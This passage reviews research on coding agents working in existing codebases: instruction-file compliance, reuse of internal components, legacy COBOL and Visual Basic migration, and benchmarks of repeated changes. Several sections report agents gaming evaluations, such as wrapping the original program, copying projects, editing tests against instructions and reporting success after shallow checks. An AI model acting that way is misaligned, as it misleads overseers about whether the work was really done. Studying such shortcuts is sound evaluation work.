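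| Model | Behavioural, no guidance | Behavioural, with RepoNorm | Contribution, no guidance | Contribution, with RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.5% | 96.0% | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94.8% | 93.8% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.6% | 90.3% | 25.3% | 33.3% |

The guidance clearly helped the agents follow contribution norms, though they still broke more than half of them. Automatically generated documentation about how each project works did not consistently help. That fits the Tiktoken case, where the agent had the facts but needed someone to state the obligation explicitly.

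With RepoNorm's guidance, 10 of DeepSeek's 121 patches passed all the functional tests and all the applicable norm checks, compared with 4 without it. This is a harsh standard because each task has about eight norms, and many patches probably failed over something small.

### What instruction files change

Teams usually pass their conventions to agents in instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help agents resolve issues. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Success was slightly higher with files written by developers and slightly lower with files generated by a language model, and costs rose by about 20%. The agents did act on the files, since they used tools named in a file far more often than tools that weren't. Meta's experiment with instruction files had similar results, with a benefit only for the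 harness that had few tools of its own.

How an AGENTS.md file affects the time and tokens an agent uses isn't settled. Voria and colleagues also cite a study by Lulla and colleagues, in which agents took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens on projects with such a file. A file may save an agent some searching, but it may also add work, such as running extra checks. Which effect is larger probably depends on the file.

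A resolve rate is also a poor way to judge a file about conventions, because its tests rarely check them. RepoNorm's guidance raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 points, but the gains in functional success were small enough to be due to chance.

Voria and colleagues tested more directly whether agents obey these files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories, and 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in force. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. Fewer than half were explicit, concrete and checkable from a commit. "Run the linter", for example, can't be checked this way because following it leaves no trace in the finished code. The researchers generated a script to check each remaining instruction, and could test 2,053 of them on at least one relevant commit.

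On average, the commits complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but few instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly due to small samples, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. But even among instructions with at least five, 86% were either always or never followed.

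The checking scripts are too unreliable to show that agents ignore more than a third of what developers tell them. One of the researchers inspected 94 scripts and found that only 71% implemented the instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. A script like that would fail almost every commit, so faulty scripts could account for a large part of the 37.3%. Other scripts erred in the agent's favour by reporting compliance whenever they found nothing to check, though the researchers filtered out most of those cases.

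The study also has no comparison with agents that lacked the file. If a file asks for ordinary Python naming, the agent would probably have used it anyway. A team could measure the effect of its own file by running the same tasks with and without the file and checking how often the agent follows the few rules the team cares about most.

### Reusing the company's own components

Reuse depends on all four steps, so it is a good overall test of how well an agent fits its work into a bespoke system. The most relevant figures come from DesignVerse, a Bucharest startup with a product to sell, which tested two widely used coding agents on 15 private codebases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defence. Each codebase was 15 to 20 years old and had over a million lines. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* that the agents used the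 organisation's own components in 55% to 59% of tasks. In the rest, they invented a component or chose a public one when an internal one existed. DesignVerse's own system, which retrieves relevant code and business documents before each step, used the internal components 92% of the time.

The comparison doesn't show how much the extra context helped. DesignVerse's system runs on a different model from the two agents, as its chief executive acknowledged, and the agents had no instruction files. DesignVerse doesn't name the agents, so nobody else can repeat the test. The 55% to 59% is more useful than the 92% because it describes agents in their standard setup, but DesignVerse sells the remedy, so it had a strong incentive to choose tasks that the agents do badly.

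SWE Atlas independently supports the general finding. Raghavendra and colleagues had agents write tests for public projects and graded how well the agents followed local practice. Models were better at following conventions that hold across a whole repository, such as the choice of testing framework, than at using the helper functions of the module they were working in. This makes sense because an agent can learn the framework from almost any test file, but has to look in the right place to find a local helper. On a private system, it also can't have seen the helper in training.

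LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that code duplication has risen 81% and reuse has fallen 70%. These changes coincide with the spread of AI coding tools, but the figures don't show how much of the duplicated code agents wrote, or whether the agents had a suitable component available to reuse.

Test writers seem to underestimate how often tests can check whether an agent reused existing code. An evaluator could temporarily replace the billing service's rounding function with one that always returns a recognisable number, and check whether that number appears on the charity's invoice. If it doesn't, the agent has rounded the total some other way. This works for any solution that calls the function, whatever the agent named its own code.

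### Rules that a formatter could enforce

A sceptic might say that most of these rules are trivial, and that a company should enforce them with a formatter (a program that rewrites code in a standard layout) or another automatic check instead of testing whether agents remember them. Much of the evidence supports this. The table shows how often agents using OpenHands, one of SWE-CC's two harnesses, followed each kind of rule.

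| Kind of rule | Agent has to find the rules | Agent has a file of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents did worst on rules such as the requirement to disclose which AI tools a contributor used. These rules matter to open-source maintainers, who have to deal with many careless AI contributions, but they don't concern the quality of the code. A harness could add the disclosure automatically. The code-quality rules include one from Django that new code must pass several formatting and checking tools, and a company can run such tools before every merge. The overall violation rate of 43.1% therefore overstates how badly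 agents' code would fit into a company's system.

RepoNorm's results also partly support the sceptic. Without guidance, agents followed 88% to 96% of the behavioural norms, and most of their lapses were in the material that accompanies a change, such as tests and changelog entries. Not all of these lapses are trivial, though, because while a missing changelog entry takes only a minute to add, a missing test means that a later change could break the new behaviour unnoticed.

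The objection fails for nontrivial rules. SWE-Gate excluded requests about formatting and naming, and SWE-SHIELD excluded simple style rules, yet agents broke about a third of the constraints in each even after reading them. A formatter would not have rejected `distinct()` in Django or caught the missing repair in Tiktoken, because detecting those faults requires knowing what the surrounding code has to handle. The maintainers who rejected working patches for METR also judged more than layout.

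Some tools can enforce structural rules as well. *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes teams that combine such tools with a language model that reviews code for semantic violations the fixed checks miss. Thoughtworks warns that agents and people both copy existing patterns, including bad ones, so a violation that gets through can be copied in the next change.

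A company should therefore automate every rule it can, let the agent see the results of those checks while it works, and evaluate it on the remaining rules, weighted by how much harm breaking them would do. A plain compliance rate gives an overlong, 72-character commit message the same weight as a change that drops a tax line from the accounts export.

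## Old languages, missing tests and migrations

Automatic checks and hidden tests work only if an evaluator can run the code and knows what it should do, and neither is certain with a legacy system. If the billing service were thirty years old, it might be a COBOL program on a mainframe, with hardly any tests and nobody left who knows why it rounds the way it does. Benchmarks leave out most systems like this, and benchmarks that include old code often ask agents to translate it into a newer language rather than change it.

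### Why old systems rarely become benchmark tasks

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) shows how many projects drop out when a benchmark needs good tests. The researchers started with 30,000 popular public repositories and looked for projects that ran on Java 8 but needed changes to run on Java 17. Only 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8, and 1,746 of those broke on Java 17. The researchers could measure test coverage, the share of code that the tests run, for 1,214 of these. Only 284, fewer than one in four, reached the 50% coverage treated as thorough enough to grade an upgrade, and licence checks left 228.

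The original environment may also be gone. For *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected abandoned Python projects that no longer work on Python 3.13. To confirm that each had once worked, they rebuilt its old environment and ran its tests there. Only 47 of 94 candidates both passed in the old environment and failed in the new one. Tests often failed even with the original version of Python, because the libraries had changed.

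COBOL programs usually take their record definitions from shared files called copybooks, so an evaluator who has only a program's source code usually can't compile it. *Portable and Secure CI/CD for COBOL* (2026) describes a tool that Bankdata had to build to fetch copybooks from the mainframe and insert them into each program before testing it elsewhere.

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of real COBOL by generating it. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) generates programs and then deliberately makes them worse, but experienced COBOL programmers still found the results too synthetic. For example, the programs had no copybooks and closed every IF block explicitly, whereas real code often ends the block with a full stop, which is easier to get wrong. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) builds its translation benchmark from HumanEval's short exercises, so its scores don't measure work on existing systems.

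A working system may have undocumented behaviour. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes "broken-as-usual" cases, in which behaviour that never met the original definition has become part of the system. A test based on that definition would count the behaviour as a bug, even if other programs now depend on it.

### Characterisation tests

A characterisation test records what existing code does with a given input, whether or not that is correct. Programmers write them before changing code that has few tests, so that they notice if they alter its behaviour by accident. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) traces the technique to Feathers (2004).

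One case in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows why it is useful to run the old program on inputs beyond those supplied. An agent had to translate a small COBOL accounting program into Python. In one run, it compared the two programs' output on the supplied data, found that every file matched, and reported success, but then failed the hidden test. In another run, the agent also ran the old program on a payment larger than the account's balance. The COBOL field had no room for a minus sign, so the program stored the negative amount without one. The agent copied this behaviour and passed.

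With simpler numbers, a characterisation test for this case might look like this:

```python
def test_payment_larger_than_balance():
    # The old program wrote 0050 for this input.
    assert balance_after(balance=100, payment=150) == "0050"
```

Nobody would put this in a specification, since the account now appears to hold 50 when it should owe 50. A sensible programmer would write code that gives −50, and the test would fail. The company would then know that it has to decide whether to keep the old behaviour.

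The same technique can supply pass-to-pass tests for a change to an old system. Before asking an agent to add the charity exemption, an evaluator could run the billing service on a few thousand past invoices and save the results. After the change, only the invoices for charities should differ. Someone has to remove or correct the saved results for charities, or the tests will fail when the agent does what finance asked.

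These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In the COBOL example, the supplied data never included an overdrawn account. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* describes a method that automatically searches for inputs that reach untested branches, and uses an agent where the search gets stuck.

Batch programs are also much easier to record than live systems. A batch program reads one file and writes another, so its old files can serve as tests. Cognition (2026) estimates that batch workloads make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. A live system's results depend on a database that has been changing for decades. In April 2026, Cognition considered agents unable to migrate live systems autonomously, although it sells agents for this kind of work.

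### Hidden rules in a twenty-year-old system

The case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, August 2026) tested an agent on a commercial system for managing shopping malls. The system is over twenty years old, has more than 200 clients and runs on Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, translated 12 of the system's features into C#. For each feature, it got the old source code, a template for the new project and written instructions, and worked through the task once with no human feedback.

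Alves, who maintains the old system, listed everything the 12 features do, which came to 160 rules and 171 database operations. The agent reproduced 70% of these 331 items correctly.

| Complexity of feature | Features | Database operations reproduced | Rules reproduced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| High | 2 | 51% | 42% | 47% |

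Only 6 of the 100 failures were faulty implementations. In the other 94, the agent left something out, even though it had access to the old code. For example, when someone saved a purchase request, the old system could email the approvers and hold the request until they approved it. The new version saved the request but never sent the email, so requests went through without this approval.

The agent did well with explicit rules, such as a function that checks whether a code already exists. It missed rules that were less visible:

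- An optional parameter, `NaoEnergia`, removes energy from a list of consumption types when it is switched on.
- A configuration value, `cfg_codigotr`, identifies a consumption code that users must not delete. The system loads this value from the database when it starts, so the source code shows that a code is protected but not which one.
- A query filter, `IdMarca > 0`, keeps invalid records out of the list of brands.

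The brand filter shows how easily such a loss could go unnoticed. *Marca* is Portuguese for brand, and `IdMarca` is a brand's number in the database. The filter is in the code for the form that loads the list, not in the class that handles brands, and the agent concentrated on the classes. Its new version loads every brand. If a tester's database contains only brands numbered 1, 2 and 3, the old and new lists are identical. To expose the difference, the tester has to add a brand numbered 0 and open both lists, because only the new one shows it. A copy of the company's real data might already contain such a brand, which is a good reason to record characterisation tests on real data.

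How the code was organised seems to have mattered at least as much as its size. The agent reproduced only 4 of the 6 rules in the brand feature, which has 926 lines, but 11 of the 12 in a feature for negotiating proposals, which has 4,158 lines. The larger feature's rules were concentrated in a few classes. Most of what the agent missed was written down in the code, which qualifies Naur's point about knowledge that can't be written in documents.

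The 70% score is for a first draft. Sessions averaged under five minutes, and a reviewer could have pointed out the missing emails in one sentence. Newer models might also do better. The grading seems sound, since a second engineer who judged the same 160 rules agreed with Alves and colleagues on 93% of them.

### Translating whole projects

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had agents translate 21 open-source projects, totalling 1.6 million lines of code, into other languages. Ordinary unit tests call a program's internal functions, so they stop working when the language changes. *RepoMod-Bench* instead tests each program from outside, through its command line or web interface. The same 11,616 tests, which the agents never see, therefore work on the original and on any translation, however the agent organises its code.

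Four combinations of agent and model, using Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on those between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and 15.3% on larger ones.

Size is only one reason for this fall. Some of the large projects need specialised knowledge, such as how to do symbolic algebra. Agents also gave up early. One produced 1,059 lines for Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines. Each agent had four hours per project, but the average run lasted between 16 and 39 minutes. A pass rate can also be a poor measure of how much work is done. In one translation of a tool that counts lines of code, a single off-by-one error caused 96% of the tests to fail.

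In a trial on 10 projects before the final experiment, the Codex agent passed 99.5% of the tests. On five, it had written a thin wrapper that ran the original program. On two others, it had used an outside library or copied an existing project. Li, Ahmed and colleagues then explicitly banned these shortcuts.

### Checking that a migration took place

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, built a benchmark around this problem. Its 20 tasks each replace a project's language, framework, platform or build tools while keeping its behaviour the same. A migration has no fail-to-pass tests. The original code already passes every behavioural test, so an agent that changes nothing gets full marks. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the original passes those too. Hong and colleagues call this problem "blindness" and use three stages to deal with it:

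1. A language model reads the old and new code and answers specific questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It judges each question three times, and the majority decides. One failed question gives the submission a score of zero.
2. The new version has to pass every one of a fixed set of checks. There are 130,118 across the 20 tasks, and all are characterisation tests that the researchers recorded by running the original.
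3. Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. An agent's opinion doesn't count. It has to produce a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

If *s* of the six agents find no difference, a submission that passed the first two stages scores 0.4 + 0.6 × *s*/6.

Eight models made 520 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. Of these, 340 passed the first stage, 88 also passed the second, and 28 passed all three. Another 30 attempts passed every fixed check but failed the first stage, so they would have received full marks if graded by tests alone. Not all of these were copies; five translated a C program into Rust almost statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so they lacked the memory safety that was the reason for the migration.

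Two researchers checked 156 of the first-stage verdicts and agreed with 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter than the researchers, so the first stage probably rejects a few genuine migrations.

Of the 340 attempts that passed the first stage, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. Four models converted a web application and failed the same single check out of 21,769, because the home page had moved from `/#/` to `/`, which would break users' bookmarks. The agents in the third stage found subtler differences. For example, one original program accepted a comma as the decimal mark in a time, while its translation treated the same time as ordinary text.

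Much of the contrast with other benchmarks comes from the strict scoring. The best configuration of Claude Opus 5 passed 92.8% of the fixed checks on average, but only 5 of its 20 migrations passed all three stages. Kimi K3 passed slightly more of the checks, 93.9%, but had only two migrations accepted. The average may matter more to a company whose programmers will finish the work, but one that wants a drop-in replacement needs to know how many migrations passed every stage.

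### Recent scores on COBOL

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) is a broad test of coding agents on old languages. COBOL makes up 46% of its tasks and Java 7 another 32%. The tasks include fixing bugs, adding features and migrating code. In April 2026, the 12 combinations of agent and model passed between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. Factory, which made the benchmark, also sells the agent that came first. The benchmark only approximates mainframe features such as transaction processing.

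COBOL was the hardest language, partly because its errors often produce no error message. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125. The program passed 24 of 29 hidden tests and ran normally, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. A faulty Java program more often stops with an error message that shows where to look.

The language also affected how the models compared. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks, but they passed 34.8% and 18.1% of the COBOL tasks, respectively. A company with a COBOL system could therefore choose the weaker model if it relied on Java results.

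Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has more recent results. Its first version includes 10 COBOL projects to translate into Java and 30 command-line programs to translate between modern languages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in late October with 69.83% of the hidden tests. The COBOL projects count for a quarter of this score, so their share follows from the published averages:

COBOL score = (overall score − 0.75 × command-line score) / 0.25

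For Sonnet 5.5, this gives (69.83 − 0.75 × 69.8) / 0.25, or about 70%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 37.5% on the command-line programs, but its COBOL score also works out at 70%, as do those of several models in between. This looks like a ceiling, perhaps because nearly every model fails the same three projects, which may be very hard or have faulty tests. The COBOL part doesn't distinguish these models, although they differ greatly on the rest. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests.

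### Recent scores on Java upgrades

Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* for MigrationBench covers version upgrades of 300 Java projects. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 71.67% of them from Java 8 to Java 17, but only 53.33% when it also had to update their dependencies to the latest major versions. The best result on *FreshBrew* in 2025 was 52.3%. *FreshBrew* also rejects an upgrade if test coverage falls by more than five percentage points, because an agent could otherwise pass by deleting failing tests or the code they cover.

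Lin and colleagues found that agents often edit tests even when told not to. They gave agents 122 abandoned Java projects to update for Java 21. Kimi K2.5 appeared to succeed on 83.6%, but this fell to 62.3% after the researchers undid its changes to the tests. GPT-5.2 did best after this correction, at 71.3%. OpenRewrite, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules, succeeded on 2.5%, though the researchers had already made the routine updates to build settings.

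Passing the old tests was also weak evidence that a project worked again. Of 34 abandoned Python projects that passed their tests after an agent changed them, 22 worked in realistic use. Only 12 of those had a relevant repair and no new faults the researchers could find.

Moving a Java application to another framework is much harder than upgrading its Java version. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) had agents move applications between three business frameworks. On whole applications, Claude Opus 4.6 produced code that compiled in 87% of cases and started in 40%, but it passed only 12% of the behavioural tests. Across five agents and 204 tasks, only one task resulted in a fully equivalent application.

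Newer models have since overtaken all those tested on Java, so the Java results probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Translating a system and changing it in place

When an agent translates a system, the old version can supply the expected result for any input. The old version is less useful when the agent is changing the system, because it can show only what should stay the same, and the agent has to work out the rest from the request. An agent doing a translation is also usually free to organise the new code as it likes, while a change has to fit the existing structure.

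A translation loses any hidden rule the agent overlooks, but a change to the existing code can leave that rule in place. If the shopping-mall company had instead asked for an extra column in the old brand list, the agent could have added it without noticing the filter, which would have kept working. For a new report that lists brands, however, the agent would have had to find the filter and apply it again. An agent that loses many rules in translation may therefore still make small changes safely, with the greatest risk where it writes new code alongside the old.

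Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents passed bug-fixing tasks about twice as often as feature tasks, and feature tasks about twice as often as migrations. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Still, a poor migration score is little reason to think an agent can't fix bugs in the same language.

An agent that scores well on migration won't necessarily make good changes to code that stays in the old language either. Agents translated Fortran into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran, so they could evidently read Fortran well enough but had trouble writing it. A company that intends to keep its Fortran would learn more from a test that requires agents to write Fortran.

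Success at translation shows that an agent can recover a lot of behaviour from old code, which helps with changes too, but it doesn't show that the agent would reuse the company's rounding function or leave unrelated code alone. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) sets up a more direct test, with 40 changes to a real business system of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. Each change has a record, hidden from the agent, of the places the agent should edit, the places it must not touch and the behaviour the change should produce.

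## Long sequences of changes to the same code

Nearly all the tasks described so far start from code that people wrote. If an agent adds a duplicate rounding function to the billing service, the next task starts from the developers' code, without the duplicate. At a company, the duplicate would still be there next month when someone asks for partial refunds. A maintainer reviewing the change might object to the duplicate, but could only estimate how much trouble it would cause later.

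A sequential benchmark keeps the agent's changes from one task to the next. For example, the agent might exempt charities, then add partial refunds to the code it has just changed, with tests after each step. This makes failures harder to interpret. If the agent manages the exemption but not the refunds, refunds may be the harder task, or the exemption may have left the code in a worse state. *ChainSWE* (2026) links real bug fixes that overlap in the code, and reports how often agents fix single bugs and whole chains. Agents would complete chains less often than single fixes even if their earlier fixes did no harm, because every fix in a chain has to succeed.

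### Benchmarks that keep the agent's code

Chen and colleagues built SWE-CI from 68 public Python projects. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an older version of a project and have to develop it until it passes the tests of a newer version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits later. An architect agent looks at which tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements, then a programmer agent implements them. This cycle repeats up to 20 times, with the requirements based on the failing tests rather than on the original commits.

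If the old version passes *n*₀ of the tests, the new version *n*₁ and the agents' current code *n*, then

progress = (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*₁ − *n*₀)

If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, the score is instead (*n* − *n*₀)/*n*₀, which reaches −1 when no tests pass. The overall score averages progress over all the rounds and can give later rounds more weight.

A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. The evidence that agents get worse over time is weaker. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, close to the 10 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may do the easy requirements first, which would make later rounds harder regardless of the code's state. The architect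 and the programmer normally use the same model, so each model partly sets its own tasks.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, grouped commits from seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. The reference solutions average 570 lines. An agent receives a milestone once it has submitted the ones that it depends on. Agents also attempted the milestones separately, starting each time from the developers' code. The score combines two measures:

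recall = tests fixed / tests to fix

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but in the continuous setting the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 38.0%. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both settings, so the fall wasn't due to harder tasks. Agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate but also kept breaking old ones.

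The score exaggerates this damage. A milestone has on average 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks 17 others has broken 0.3% of the old tests, yet its precision is 18/35, or 51%, and its score is 68%. If it never gets those tests passing again, they can count against it at later milestones too. The agent also works through all the milestones in one session, so some of the fall may come from the length of the session rather than the state of the code.

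In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start each problem from an empty folder and extend their own program at every later step. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, agents build a code search tool that at first handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later steps add other languages, patterns based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. The specification covers only what the program should do, so agents choose the design, and an agent that ties its first version closely to Python makes its own later work harder.

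No agent passed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8% of steps. It passed all the tests for the new step on 28.1% of steps.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written repositories. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human repositories. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' code also eroded five times as fast per step, but this isn't a fair comparison of speed because a step in SlopCodeBench adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines.

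Instructions to avoid sloppy code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the instructions generally didn't stop code from getting worse over the steps, and GPT-5.5 passed fewer steps with them (9.2%). These results don't show whether eroded code causes later failures.

### Running the same task from two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, designed an experiment to separate the difficulty of a task from the code an agent inherits. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 public Python projects. It works like this:

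1. They apply the developers' three patches in order and check that the tests for earlier changes still pass after each one, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code must be responsible.
2. The agent does the first task, and they keep its version of the code.
3. The agent does the second task twice. One attempt starts from the code with the developers' first patch, and the other from the code with the agent's own first change. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests are the same, and each attempt is a new session with no memory of earlier work.
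4. The agent does the third task twice in the same way, starting once from the developers' first two patches and once from its own first two changes.
5. They subtract the success rate on the developers' code from the success rate on the agent's own code.

The agent also did the first task twice, starting from identical code each time. Its results differed by 1.8 points, which shows how much they vary by chance.

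Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at second and third tasks. On average, agents solved about 46% of these tasks when starting from the developers' code and 40% when starting from their own, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The loss was 4.0 points on second tasks and 7.2 on third tasks, so it may grow further in longer sequences.

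A stricter standard requires the agent to solve the new task and keep all the tests for earlier changes passing. By this standard, the success rate is 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agent's own code. Even on the developers' code, agents broke a test for an earlier change in about a quarter of the tasks they solved.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code failed any earlier test. The table shows how much the success rate changes, in percentage points, when agents start from their own code.

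| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | New task | New task and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |

When the two groups are weighted by size, about 92% of the 5.6-point loss comes from code that already failed an earlier test. The −21.9 figure is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against the agent unless it repairs the fault, even though the task doesn't ask for that repair. But agents were also less likely to solve the new task.

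One case comes from python-unidiff, a library that reads patches. The first task was to add a function that builds a set of patches from text.

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent
```

The developers' version makes the text behave like an open file. The agent's version drops the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The second task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier mistake and failed.

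Two-thirds of the agents' starting points had such a failure, which is probably more than a well-run team would tolerate. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they couldn't know anything was wrong. At a company, whoever asked for the first change might have noticed the fault before asking for the second. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, which a team would certainly have noticed. In another 26%, the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of these tests may be too strict, like the pylint test that required `get_annotation`. Agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task when the inherited code had the right names but gave wrong results.

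Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes all the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. After removing a few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, they rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but only under the stricter standard. For the new task alone, the interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

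The projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file. Poor structure has little chance to cause trouble over three changes of that size. The result is good evidence that broken behaviour matters most at first, but weak evidence that duplicate functions would be harmless after fifty changes to the billing service.

One of their cases shows that code that passes its tests can still cause failures later. The task was to make parse_crontab, which reads schedules for automatic jobs, work under Python 3. The developers redefined an outdated name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used the old name elsewhere, so the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task for a reason unrelated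 to the request.

Agents may have more trouble when they start from unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) compares agents' performance from a clean start with their performance from code that contains incomplete earlier work. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 75.4% of the time when it started from the unfinished code on DeepSWE tasks it had solved from a clean start. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since an agent that solves a task once won't solve it every time, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so many.

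### Whether agent code is harder to build on

Patel, Hou and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026). They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of some of the functions involved. An agent rewrote those functions from a description. The same agent then attempted the original task twice, once with the human functions and once with its own. The rewritten code had to pass all the pass-to-pass tests and still fail the fail-to-pass tests, so that it restored the old behaviour without already solving the task.

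Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Adding up the published counts gives success rates of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. Chance alone doesn't explain this gap, because in the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt started from human code 64% of the time.

Both studies therefore found that agents lose about five points by building on agent code, but they differ on the cause. The loss remained in the study by Patel and colleagues even though all the agent code passed the existing tests, whereas in the study by Pan and colleagues it mostly disappeared once earlier tests passed.

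Behaviour that the tests don't cover may be part of the explanation. Patel and colleagues found that agents often changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, for example by returning a default value where the human code would have raised an error. After such changes, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. A language model traced about a fifth of the failures they examined directly to these differences. In these cases, much as in python-unidiff, the inherited code had a fault that mattered for the next task, but the existing tests hadn't caught it.

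Other differences between the experiments could also contribute:

- Patel and colleagues used larger tasks. The loss averaged 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring, so structural problems may appear only when a change is large enough.
- The original functions come from well-known public projects. A model may remember them from training, which would make the human version easier to work with for reasons unrelated to its quality. Pan and colleagues used smaller and probably less familiar projects.
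- The filter removed any agent code that had already solved the later task. That kept the two tasks separate, but may also have removed some cases in which the agent's code was the better starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 eligible tasks remained, depending on the model.

Neither study found that standard complexity measures of the inherited code predicted when agent code would make the next task fail. This weakens the case for using SlopCodeBench's erosion score to predict later problems, though two or three steps may be too few for erosion to matter. Running all the earlier tests after each change seems more useful. For a legacy system with few tests, the result from Patel and colleagues is more relevant, since an agent could change a lot of behaviour without failing a test.

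### Whether agents learn a repository as they work

Pan and colleagues erased the agent's memory between tasks, so they couldn't observe whether agents, like human newcomers, improve as they get to know a system. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from one repository in a single session and let them keep their conversation and their own notes and files. They restored the developers' code before each task, so any change in performance came from experience rather than from code left from earlier tasks.

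The agents worked faster but didn't solve more tasks. The three models opened 24% to 32% fewer files than when they did the tasks separately, and they started editing sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of their usual success rates, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost more than five points. DeepSeek also edited existing test files 542 times, up from 56. GPT-5.4 became less consistent, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Letting the models keep much more of the raw conversation made all three worse.

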